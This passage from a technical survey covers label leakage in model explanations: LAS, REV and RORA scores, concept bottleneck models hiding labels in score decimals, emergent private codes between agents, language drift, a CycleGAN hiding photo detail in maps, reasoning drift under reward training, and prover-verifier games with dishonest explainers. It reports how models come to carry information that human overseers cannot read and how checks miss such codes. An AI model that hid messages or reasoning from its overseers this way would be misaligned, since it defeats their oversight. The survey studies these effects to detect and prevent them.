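where p is the probability that the reader gives to the model's answer. The first term rewards explanations that help a reader who has the input. The second penalises explanations that reveal the answer without it.

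The weight α was 0.8 or 0.9 in the experiments, so the penalty was much weaker than the reward. If the reader would otherwise guess among three answers, stating the answer raises both probabilities from a third to nearly 1. With α = 0.8, that lowers the loss by about 0.66, so training still favors leaking. The penalty can outweigh the reward only when the reader could already work out most of the answer from the input.

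The table compares this training with ordinary training. Hase and colleagues ran the ordinary version with three random seeds and the game with one.

| Task | When the model explains | LAS, three ordinary runs | LAS, after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | Without its answer as input | −15.8, −5.6, −4.7 | −10.1 |
| Language inference | With its answer as input | 4.3, 2.1, 2.2 | 3.0 |
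| Quiz | Without its answer as input | −7.1, −5.4, −3.5 | −6.3 |
| Quiz | With its answer as input | −1.3, 0.3, 6.3 | 3.1 |

In the last setting, the share of leaking explanations fell from 86% to 75%. Hase and colleagues compared the game with the first ordinary run in each row and found one statistically significant gain, from −15.8 to −10.1. The other two ordinary runs in that row did better than the game, so the gain may be due to an unlucky first run. A reinforcement learning version was unstable and reduced LAS on the quiz to −9.2 for the model that was given its answer as input when writing explanations.

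LAS would also miss some codes. The reader that computes it trains on the explainer's own sentences, so it can learn a private code. If the code can be read only with the input, the explanation alone won't reveal the answer, and LAS will count the code as a real gain.

### REV and RORA

LAS counts right and wrong predictions, so it can't distinguish a sentence that restates the answer from one that adds a fact. REV compares each explanation r with a deliberately empty one, b, which combines the question and the answer in a statement. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One reader, g′, receives only b, and another, g, receives both. For a label y,

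$$\text{REV}=\log g[r,b](y)-\log g'[b](y)$$

If adding the explanation raises the label's probability from 0.6 to 0.9, the score is log(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.41. An explanation that repeats b should score about zero.

On commonsense questions, human explanations from a carefully written collection scored 0.79, compared with 0.24 for a collection with known quality problems. Human explanations from e-SNLI scored 0.08, and generated explanations for the same items scored below 0.01. Chen and colleagues attribute these low scores to templates such as "A implies B".

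Some low e-SNLI scores could also come from the baseline b, which itself contains the answer. In the dog example, the word "indicates" gives away the label. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RORA* that if b already determines the label, no explanation can add anything, so even a good one scores about zero.

RORA instead tries to make the reader insensitive to leaking words.

1. A small, simple network learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. Jiang and colleagues chose a simple one because it can pick up giveaway words but not a line of reasoning.
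2. They identify the words that influence this network most and blank them out.
3. A language model fills the blanks once for each possible label, which produces versions of the explanation that point to different answers.
4. A new reader trains on all the versions, always with the true label, and a penalty discourages it from using words that predict the label in one version but not in another.
5. The score is the average increase in the log-probability of the true label when this reader gets the explanation, compared with a reader that gets only the question.

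Jiang and colleagues tested the scores on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written facts for that question included that he is a person and that people can ride horses. A good score should be about the same for these facts with or without the answer attached, and much lower for the answer alone.

| Score | Facts | Facts plus the answer | Question and answer restated | Answer alone |
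|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Only RORA passes. It also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human judges, while REV almost reversed that order. For individual explanations, RORA's correlation with human ratings was still modest, at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. Jiang and colleagues also note that RORA doesn't check whether an explanation is true.

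The simple network in step 1 also limits what RORA can detect. It finds giveaway words such as "True" or "implies", but a jointly trained pair could develop a code that depends on word order or on a combination of phrases, and RORA would probably miss it.

### Large language models as readers

More recent tests often use a large language model as the reader, without training it on the explanations. This makes a private code less likely, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) identifies two other problems.

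The reader can often predict the model's answer without the explanation. In the tests, the model being explained was right on half of the items and wrong on the other half, so a reader that always gave the correct answer would match it 50% of the time. With only the task description and class names, the reader matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets, apparently because it made many of the same mistakes. Adding explanations changed the reader's predictions only slightly.

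An earlier protocol renamed the classes "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on to prevent this. Poché and colleagues then tested an "explanation" that only identified the predicted class, for example by linking Class_0 with "surgeon". It contained no information about how the model had reached its prediction, but it scored higher than every other concept-based explanation because it revealed what the anonymous labels stood for. They recommend including such a leaking baseline whenever a test hides the class names.

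Researchers don't always treat it as a problem when an explanation gives away the label. *READER* (2026) describes a system that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text and gives reasons for its verdict. A classifier recovered the verdict from these reasons with 99.8% accuracy, even after the researchers masked words such as "AI" and "human". The paper presents this as evidence that the reasons are consistent with the verdict. The e-SNLI templates were also consistent with their labels, however, and consistency doesn't show that the reasons produced the verdict. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) is more cautious with reasoning text and removes credit when the passage shown to a reader already contains the answer.

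### How 0.83 instead of 0.80 can carry a label

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, restrict the explanation to a fixed list of concepts that people have chosen. The explainer gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the concept is present in the image. The reader predicts the label from these scores alone. If the explainer wrongly gives "claws" a high score, a person can set that score to 0, and the reader updates its prediction.

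The explainer could hide a code in the decimal places of its scores, even though each score has a stated meaning. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a model that has to distinguish cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so the concepts don't help. The explainer could still reveal the label through scores like these.

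| Image | Fur | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Dog | 0.80 | 0.83 |

To a person, all four scores mean "probably present". The reader can subtract one from the other and identify the animal every time.

This code makes the explainer's concept scores only slightly less accurate. In joint training, the two models minimise the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, which penalises scores that disagree with the human annotations. Suppose the explainer would otherwise score both concepts at 0.83. Lowering one to 0.80 increases the concept loss by log(0.83/0.80) ≈ 0.037. If cats and dogs are equally common, the code reduces the label loss from log 2 ≈ 0.69 to almost zero. The code therefore lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 19. Havasi and colleagues tested values of 1 and below.

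### Leakage without joint training

Koh and colleagues' models can be trained in three ways, which differ in what the reader learns from.

- In independent training, the reader learns from the human annotations, which are all 0 or 1. It never trains on the explainer's scores.
- In sequential training, the explainer first learns the concepts and then stays fixed. The reader learns from its scores.
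- In joint training, both learn at once, and the explainer also gets a signal from the label loss.

Concept scores can leak the label even in sequential training, where the explainer should have no incentive to develop a code because it finishes learning before the reader starts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their task was to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both was always no. A reader given those true answers could only guess, but one trained on the explainer's scores reached 69% accuracy.

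The scores leak because they depend on how close an image is to the explainer's boundary between "4" and "not a 4". An image that looks a little like a 4 gets a higher score than one that looks nothing like it. These small differences preserve some of the layout of the data, and the reader learns to use them. The explainer hasn't adapted to the reader, so the two didn't develop a code together. But a person who saw the reader relying on "is a 4" would draw the same false conclusion.

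Joint training makes the problem worse, especially when an important concept is missing. In another experiment, the label was positive if at least two of three independent numbers were positive. Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model concepts for only two of the numbers. Those two determine the label half the time and leave a 50% chance of either label otherwise, so predictions based on them alone can't exceed 75% accuracy. The jointly trained model exceeded 90% because its two concept scores also contained information about the third number.

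Mahinpei and colleagues tried to prevent leakage by adding an unlabelled slot for the missing concept, but the slot didn't reliably learn the third number, and the two named scores still contained information about it. Training the concepts to be uncorrelated didn't stop leakage either, because two uncorrelated quantities can still contain a lot of information about each other.

### Yes-or-no concepts and side channels

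Havasi and colleagues used "hard" concepts instead, so the reader receives only a yes or a no for each concept. The reader trains on the human annotations, separately from the explainer.

The plain version predicts each concept separately, so it may report both fur and scales, although no animal in the data has both. The improved version predicts them one at a time, taking its earlier answers into account. The table gives results for identifying 200 bird species from 112 concepts, and for predicting a hospital warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The concept columns show how often the model got every concept right at once.

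| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, species | Hospital, all concepts | Hospital, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| Scores, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% | 38.7% | 47.6% |
| Scores, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Scores, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Yes or no, separate | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Yes or no, one at a time | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

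The joint model with λ = 0.01 identified the species of 82.1% of the birds but got every concept right for only one bird in a thousand. Its concept scores therefore conveyed the species rather than describing the bird.

Human corrections show the same thing. When Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the yes-or-no models became more accurate, while the sequential and joint score models quickly got worse. Setting the score for "fur" to exactly 1 erases any information held in its decimals.

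The plain yes-or-no model's species accuracy was about three points lower than the best joint model's, and the improved version's was one point lower. The improved version took longer to train, however. The paper gives approximate training times of 4.6 hours for the improved bird model and 53 minutes for a score model.

Training the two models separately is what prevents a code here. Removing the decimals wouldn't be enough, because the model's 112 yes-or-no answers could carry 112 bits, and naming one of 200 species takes fewer than 8. Even with separate training, yes-or-no concepts can carry more information than their names suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues sorted digit images by arbitrary dividing lines with no human meaning and used the results as concepts. A model could tell odd digits from even with 56% accuracy using one such concept, and with 78% accuracy using 100. With decimal scores,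 100 concepts allowed 92% accuracy.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that with enough random concepts, a single layer of scores is very likely to keep the classes separable. The paper therefore splits the decision into a tree of smaller ones, each with its own concepts. The total number of random concepts needed then grows with the number of branching points.

If the list of concepts is incomplete, yes-or-no answers lose accuracy that leaking scores would have kept. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel for this case, a set of unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the model learns from the label. It brought accuracy up to that of the joint score model, and human corrections still worked. The side channel explains nothing by itself, but users can switch it off, and it allows an estimate of how much the named concepts leave out:

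$$C=\frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

Here I is mutual information, c is the named concepts, x is the input and y is the label. C is 1 when the named concepts contain all the information about the label that the input contains.

Mahinpei and colleagues see some value in leakage for a similar reason. If scores predict the label much better than yes-or-no concepts do, the concept list is probably incomplete, and an expert can look for what is missing.

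### Measuring the leak

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ give about the label once the true concepts c are known:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

In the cat and dog example, the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about the label and the scores remove it, so the leakage is one bit. The formula resembles the penalty in STRIPE-X, which also holds an explanation's content fixed and measures what else the explanation reveals. The formula's two entropies must be estimated from data, so the accuracy of the result depends on the models used to estimate them.

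*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two other published measures. Concept-task leakage is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does, averaged over the concepts. Interconcept leakage is how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do. Concept-task leakage is measured one concept at a time, so it could underestimate leakage when the label is encoded in which of two scores is higher.

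An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 and 0.012 on these measures, and a version that represents each concept as a probability distribution scored 0.108 and 0.041. A fourth design, ECBM, scored almost zero on both, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts therefore don't explain the prediction.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the idea behind the missing 4s and 5s into a more direct test. It gives each training image the concept annotations of another image picked at random, then retrains the whole model. The annotations are now unrelated to the image and its label, so a model that relies on the concepts' meaning should do no better than chance (10% for a task with ten classes), and any accuracy above that is leakage. The paper's own model passed. The test shows whether a design can leak when its concepts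 are useless, but a model trained on proper annotations may leak more or less than the retrained one.

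## Codes that emerge when agents learn to communicate

In a concept bottleneck model, "fur" has a meaning before training begins, though the model's scores for it can depart from that meaning. Researchers who study emergent communication often give two networks a set of symbols with no preset meaning, reward both for solving a task together, and then work out what the symbols have come to mean. One network, the sender, has information that the other, the receiver, needs, so the pair works much like an explainer and a reader.

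### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the underlying problem in his 1969 book *Convention*. In his signalling game, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who gets only that signal and chooses an action. Each state has one right action, and both players gain if the receiver picks it. The simplest version, set out in *Convention for One Thought* (2026), has two states and two signals.

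Suppose the states are rain and sun, both equally likely, and the receiver must decide whether to take an umbrella. The signals are the words "rain" and "sun". Each player can use the words normally or swap them, and both earn 1 if the receiver makes the right choice.

| | Receiver reads the words normally | Receiver swaps them |
|---|---|---|
| Sender uses the words normally | 1 | 0 |
| Sender swaps them | 0 | 1 |

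Two players who both say "sun" for rain do as well as two who speak ordinary English. In either case, a player who changes alone loses the entire payoff, so both arrangements are equilibria.

Nothing in the game favours the ordinary meaning during learning either. If the sender uses the words normally with probability p and the receiver with probability q, their average payoff is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

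Raising p changes this payoff at a rate of 2q − 1. If q is 0.51, the sender gains by moving towards normal usage, and if q is 0.49, it gains by moving towards swapped usage. Players who start near the middle therefore end up in one system or the other by chance. They can also get stuck with no system, where the sender says "rain" in all weathers and the receiver ignores it. They are then right half the time, and neither can improve on that alone.

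With n states and n signals, there are n! perfect codes. For 64 states, that is about 10⁸⁹.

### A separate symbol for every object

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, built a game with 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four line styles. One network, the answerer, received an object. The other, the questioner, had to find out two of the object's attributes, such as colour and shape, by exchanging single symbols with the answerer over two rounds of question and answer. Both networks got a reward of 1 if the questioner named both attributes correctly and −10 otherwise.

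The pair always learned to solve the game perfectly on the training objects. Kottur and colleagues then tested the pair on the remaining fifth of the objects, which combined familiar attributes in new ways.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% |

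When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own code. For example, the replies 14 and 31 meant a filled red triangle, and so did 40 and 1. Such a scheme works like a codebook, so it fails on any object without an entry.

In the second version, the questioner used its first symbol to indicate which two attributes it needed, and the answerer replied with a pair of symbols that had a meaning only in combination. A person might have expected the networks to use one question symbol for each attribute and one answer symbol for each attribute value, since this version provides that many.

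The third version ruled out such schemes. Two replies with four possible symbols each allow 16 combinations, the same as the number of possible value pairs for two attributes. Without a memory, the answerer also couldn't give a symbol one meaning in the first round and another in the second. The questioner now used Y to ask for the shape and X to ask for the colour, and the answerer had a consistent reply for each value.

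Limiting the message's capacity worked here because the message needed to carry four bits and could carry no more. A similar limit would not stop a rationale from encoding a positive-or-negative label, which needs only one bit. The resulting language was still private, since a person would have to learn from examples that the symbol 1 meant "triangle" after Y and "blue" after X.

### Networks that can discuss random noise

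Symbols can look meaningful when they aren't. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated an earlier referential game, in which a receiver has to pick out the thing a sender is describing. The sender and receiver were networks that received the same two photographs of different kinds of object, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender was also given the target's identity and sent one of 100 symbols. In a harder version, the receiver got different photographs of the same two kinds of object, which was meant to make the networks communicate about beavers in general.

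Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with chance at 50%.

| Trained on | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different photographs | 98 | 83 | 87 |

Noise contains no recognizable objects, so the networks must have been able to communicate about something else. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped the target within a pair of noise inputs, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. This suggests that a symbol described how the target differed from the other input, in some property with no English name.

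The networks' internal representations support this reading. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how closely the similarities between images match across two sets of representations, with 1 for a perfect match. In the easier game, the sender and receiver scored 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the image features they started from. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the image features to −0.27 in the sender's representations, while the similarity between a cabin and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

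The task required only one bit of information, because the choice was between two images. But harder games may allow the same shortcut. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) studies a game with 128 images to choose from and points out that networks could win by turning low-level image content, perhaps even pixels, into a kind of fingerprint.

### When "punk" means "child"

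Networks that already know English should have an advantage, because they begin with shared meanings. In the umbrella game, two players who start close to normal usage will stay there. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) tested whether this holds in a richer task.

In one experiment, one network learned to translate French into English and another learned to translate English into German, both from transcripts of talks. The two were then joined and trained together on picture captions. The first network got a reward when the second gave a high probability to the correct German caption, and no reward for the English in between.

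Lee and colleagues scored both languages with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Researchers call this language drift. One English message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times, yet the German correctly mentioned a man.

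Some words acquired new meanings. One pair of networks used "punk" for a child in 15 of the 35 captions whose English reference contained "child". No training text used "punk" that way, so the networks had developed the meaning between them.

Most of the improvement in German didn't depend on drift. When Lee and colleagues froze the first network and trained only the second, the German score still reached 22.37. Training both networks added the remaining two points, but the English collapsed.

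### An aerial photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN is a system that converts images from one style to another and back. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns the map back into a photograph. Part of the training loss is

$$\|G(F(x)) - x\|,$$

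the difference between the original photograph and the reconstruction. Two further networks check that the maps and photographs look realistic.

A map contains far less detail than a photograph, so a perfect reconstruction should be impossible. But in one case G restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof that the map showed as plain grey. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern even in areas that looked empty.

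The hidden signal was fragile. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as far stronger noise did, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the signal. Slight corruption is therefore an easy test for such a code, though it wouldn't catch a code like "punk", which survives any change too small to alter the word.

Both networks contributed to the code. Chu and colleagues could make G produce almost any chosen photograph by adding a faint signal to an unrelated map. The signal needed became weaker during training as G learned to respond to ever smaller differences. The researchers suggest giving the map an extra channel to hold the missing detail, similar to the side channel that Havasi and colleagues added to concept models.

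### Where the comparison with rationales stops

Agents that learn to communicate have the same incentive to develop a code as jointly trained rationale models, but their messages aren't meant to explain decisions. It therefore makes no sense to call a symbol for a filled red triangle unfaithful. The private language matters only to someone who wants to understand it or use it to communicate with the agents.

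The codes also differ in what they contain. A message that uses "punk" to mean "child" still has all its content, so anyone who learns the substitution can read it. Decoding the first-word/last-word rationale yields only the label "negative", because the rationale never included the evidence, "dull" and "no head". A remedy that restores words' ordinary meanings could therefore fix the translation problem and still leave a rationale useless.

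### Penalties, pictures and human listeners

Lee and colleagues tried two additions to the first network's reward:

$$\log p(\text{German} \mid \text{message}) + \beta_1 \log p_{\text{LM}}(\text{message}) + \beta_2 \log p(\text{image} \mid \text{message})$$

The second term uses a language model to penalise messages that are improbable as English. The third is higher when a separate network can match the message to the picture the caption describes.

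The language-model term raised the English score from 12.38 to between 21.63 and 25.05, depending on the text used to train the language model. It also improved the German. But this term rewards fluency regardless of meaning, and some words still changed their meanings. With both the language-model and picture terms, the English score was between 23.65 and 26.24, and Lee and colleagues found no more cases like "punk". The picture term alone raised the English score only to 14.20, and it needs content that a picture can show.

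BLEU doesn't measure whether people would understand the messages well enough to act on them. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) tested this with a referential game about cartoon scenes. A sender trained only on the game succeeded 98% of the time with its own receiver but 50% of the time with people, which is no better than chance.

Lazaridou and colleagues started with a network that could already write captions. Training it on the game reduced its success with people from 78% to 62%, or to 69% with a penalty for moving away from the original caption model. When they instead froze the caption model and trained a small network to choose among 20 of its captions, people succeeded up to 86% of the time.

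A sender can develop a code even when it only chooses among good captions. In another test, the sender could only pick from captions that people had written about the target image, so every message was fluent and true. As Lazaridou and colleagues let joint training adjust more parts of the two networks, success with the trained receiver rose from 88% to 96%, while success with people fell from 92% to 88%. In one case, the sender chose "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both images, so people had to guess, but the receiver picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift. It is the closest match to a rationale that signals the label, because the code lies in which true statement the sender selects.

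They also replaced the jointly trained receiver with one trained on human captions and then frozen. This raised success with people from 69% to 75% for the sender with the penalty and from 81% to 86% for one of the caption-choosing systems. It made little difference to another, and a fourth sender did slightly worse.

### Relearning from a seed

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) took a different approach to the same translation game. They started with a pair of agents that knew English, called the seed, and repeated the following cycle.

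1. Copy the current pair, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the German score for 4,000 steps, during which its English may begin to drift.
3. Let the teacher translate French sentences into English, and train the student's first network to imitate them for only 200 steps.
4. Train the student's second network for 300 steps to understand the new messages.

The short imitation phase is meant to filter out arbitrary quirks, since a student that studies its teacher only briefly should pick up regular patterns more easily. In most cycles, a language model did assign a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's.

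The table compares this method with the earlier ones. The 2019 figures come from Lee and colleagues, who used a language model trained on all their texts. The 2020 figures come from Lu and colleagues.

| Year | Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| 2019 | Game only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| 2019 | Game and language model | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| 2019 | Game, language model and pictures | 24.75 | 28.08 |
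| 2020 | Before the game | 29.39 | 15.68 |
| 2020 | Game only | 14.50 | 27.11 |
| 2020 | Game mixed with ordinary translation lessons | 29.73 | 27.35 |
| 2020 | Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 |

Seeded iterated learning kept the English score at its original level and gave the highest German score. Mixing in ordinary translation training did nearly as well. With more of this training, the English score rose to 30.84 but the German score fell to 24.64.

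The game still rewarded drift, however. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept improving. The system also produced some strange messages that the average score doesn't reflect, such as "the dataare are ahead of the datad" for "the skiers are in front of the lodge". The original pair had trouble with rare words too, so not all of this is drift, but "datad" appears in several unrelated captions.

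In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), Lu and colleagues report that the version with lessons can collapse late in training, while seeded iterated learning makes the network worse at predicting text written by people. They combine the two methods to reduce both problems.

### Language models that leave English

Large language models start with far better English than these networks, but they can also depart from it. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to invent a concise language for describing one of ten images to another copy of the model. With descriptions of about 10 characters, the receiver identified the right flag 89% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary English. A receiver that didn't know about the invented language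 did 10 to 15 percentage points worse on flags and 30 to 40 points worse on scenes of geometric shapes.

This tests ability, because the model is told to invent a language, but tight word limits can also lead a model to invent words without being told to. When GPT-4o had to describe a geometric scene in one ordinary word, it made up the word 64% of the time, but it made up almost none when allowed two words.

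In *GlossoGen* (2026), Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues studied pairs of agents that had to treat a fictional alien. One agent observed the symptoms, the other had the instructions, and every character they sent used up time. The agents kept to English when they had a budget of 2,000 characters, but developed codes when they had only 150 and could discuss their performance between rounds. One pair of GPT 5.4 agents used "@L12gA" to mean a gentle 12-second tone near all six faces of the alien, starting from the left.

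The models' parameters never changed, so the agents were not jointly trained. They needed the discussions to set up a code, and without them they generally failed at the tighter budget. An overseer can use these discussions as a dictionary for the code, an advantage that a trained code doesn't offer.

These experiments also bear on another remedy for drift, changing partners. A private code is useless with a receiver that hasn't learned it, so a sender that meets many receivers should have a reason to keep to the common language. Agarwal and colleagues used a population of agents in this way in 2019. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced one agent with a newcomer after 14 rounds, though preventing codes wasn't their aim. The newcomer could study messages and actions from up to ten earlier rounds, but not the discussions.

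Newcomers did better the more rounds they had studied, although results varied widely. In one of the best cases, a GPT 5.4 team succeeded in 97.0% of rounds with the newcomer, compared with 84.8% for the original pair. In one of the worst, an Opus 4.7 team's success rate dropped from 93.9% to 54.5%. Some newcomers asked about unfamiliar symbols with messages such as "P7?". Even Llama 3.3, which never developed a code of its own, partly learned some codes that Sonnet 4.6 agents had created. So changing partners won't necessarily bring a sender back to English if the new partners can learn the code by watching.

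*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing agents on the same events and restricting them to terms they apply in the same way. This reduced disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% in fine-tuned language models. But the test only compares agents with one another, so two agents that both call a child a "punk" would pass.

Drift can also occur when a single model writes reasoning before its answer and training rewards only the answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three small models on school mathematics, either with such rewards or by imitating written solutions. They asked other models to guess each final answer from part of the reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, the reward-trained reasoning was harder for other models to follow, including other copies trained with the same rewards, which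 suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no drift.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the highest reward a model can reach, and they suggest that readable reasoning may therefore reduce performance. The proof supports a much weaker claim, because it measures drift as the distance between the model's whole output, reasoning and answer together, and human writing. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that never did would count as infinitely far from them, however clearly it wrote. The paper has no experiment on this point. In the translation game, freezing the first network or giving it the most lessons protected the English but made the German worse than it was with unrestricted joint training. The language-model and picture terms and seeded iterated learning all protected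 the English and also improved the German.

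## Training the reader against a dishonest explainer

Several earlier remedies stop the explainer and reader from adapting to each other, for example by freezing the reader. Another remedy keeps joint training but adds a second, dishonest explainer that tries to make the reader give the wrong answer. The reader must therefore learn to accept only evidence that the dishonest explainer can't find. Class-wise rationalization applied this idea to text in 2019, and later work developed it into a general method with its own tests and guarantees.

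### Completeness and soundness

The method calls the explainer the prover and the reader the verifier. Both terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier.

- Completeness is how often the reader gives the right answer when the honest explainer chooses the explanation.
- Soundness is how often the reader avoids a wrong answer when the dishonest explainer chooses it. Many versions let the reader answer "don't know", which counts as avoiding a wrong answer.

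Ordinary joint training rewards only completeness, and the first-word/last-word code has a completeness of 100%. But a dishonest explainer can make the reader answer "negative" for a positive review by keeping the review's first word. Every review has a first and a last word, so the explainer can always mislead the reader this way, and soundness is 0%.

Training the reader on both the honest and the dishonest explainer should break the code in the same way as in class-wise rationalization. Once the dishonest explainer copies the code, the reader's best response to a lone first or last word is "don't know", so the honest explainer does better by showing real evidence such as "dull" and "no head".

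*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the same sequence with pictures of boats and islands. Every picture contains both sea and sky. In the first code, the explainer shows the sea for boats and the sky for islands.

The soundness test also detects some omissions that accuracy misses. In Puli and colleagues' coin example, a third coin determines which of two other coins gives the label. If the honest explainer shows only the coin that gives the label, the reader is always right. But the dishonest explainer can show the other coin, which has the wrong value half the time, so soundness is only 50%. The reader can prevent this by insisting on seeing the third coin as well.

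### Why the order of play matters

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, use a single explainer that always argues for "yes". It is honest when the right answer is "yes" and dishonest when it is "no". The reader receives the input x as well as the explainer's message z, but has too little capacity to solve the problem alone. With y as the right answer (1 for "yes"), the two losses are

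$$L_{\text{reader}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y\mid x,z)\big],\qquad L_{\text{explainer}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(1\mid x,z)\big]$$

where p is the probability that the reader gives to an answer. Whether this game leads to reliable explanations depends on who commits to a strategy first, and on whether the players already know the input. Anil and colleagues analyse all eight possible orders, which fall into four groups.

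| Order | What can go wrong | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? |
|---|---|---|
| The reader knows the input before choosing a strategy | It adopts the right answer to that one input and ignores the explainer | No |
| Explainer, then reader, then input | The explainer reveals nothing | No |
| Both at once, then input | The reader may ignore the explainer | No |
| Reader first, input later | Nothing | Yes |

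In the second row, the explainer is optimized against a reader that adapts perfectly to whatever strategy it uses. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common. If the messages reveal nothing, the reader gives "yes" a probability of 50%, and the explainer's loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the messages let the reader reach 90% confidence in either answer, the loss is 0.11 half the time and 2.30 the other half, an average of 1.20. The explainer therefore minimizes its loss by revealing nothing.

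The third row has the same problem as the umbrella game, in which the receiver can ignore the signal and neither player can then do better by changing only their own strategy.

In the last row, the reader commits to a rule first, and its loss is measured against the explainer's best attempt to exploit that rule. A reader that committed to the first-word/last-word code would accept every false claim, so a sound rule gives it a lower loss. Anil and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this kind, called a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, is necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound protocol. The proof assumes that such a protocol exists and that the two models can represent it.

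Training in exactly this order takes a lot of computation, because each update to the reader has to account for how the explainer would respond. Anil and colleagues instead updated the two in turn. To test the result, they froze the reader and then either kept training the explainer against it or optimised the messages directly. They needed this test because a reader with high accuracy during training might only have learned to recognise some habit of the explainer's that gave away the answer.

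In the main experiment, each image was a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares containing one plus sign, and the reader had to identify the plus sign's colour. The reader could process only part of the image, so it relied on the explainer to show it where to look. After training in the game, the frozen reader accepted every true claim and kept at least 99% of its resistance to false ones under both attacks. A reader trained with a fully cooperative explainer also accepted every true claim, but it scored zero against false ones. The paper calls this score precision in some places and specificity in others, but it must be specificity, the share of false claims rejected, because precision can't be zero when the reader accepts every true claim.

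### A lower limit on the evidence

Wäldchen and colleagues return to the select-then-predict design, in which the reader receives only the selected features. They name the reader Arthur, the honest explainer Merlin and the dishonest one Morgana, after the Merlin-Arthur protocol in complexity theory. They aim to use completeness and soundness to calculate how informative Merlin's selections must be.

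They measure this with average precision:

$$\Pr(M)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\,P_x\big(c(x)=c(y)\;\big|\;M(y)\subseteq x\big)\Big]$$

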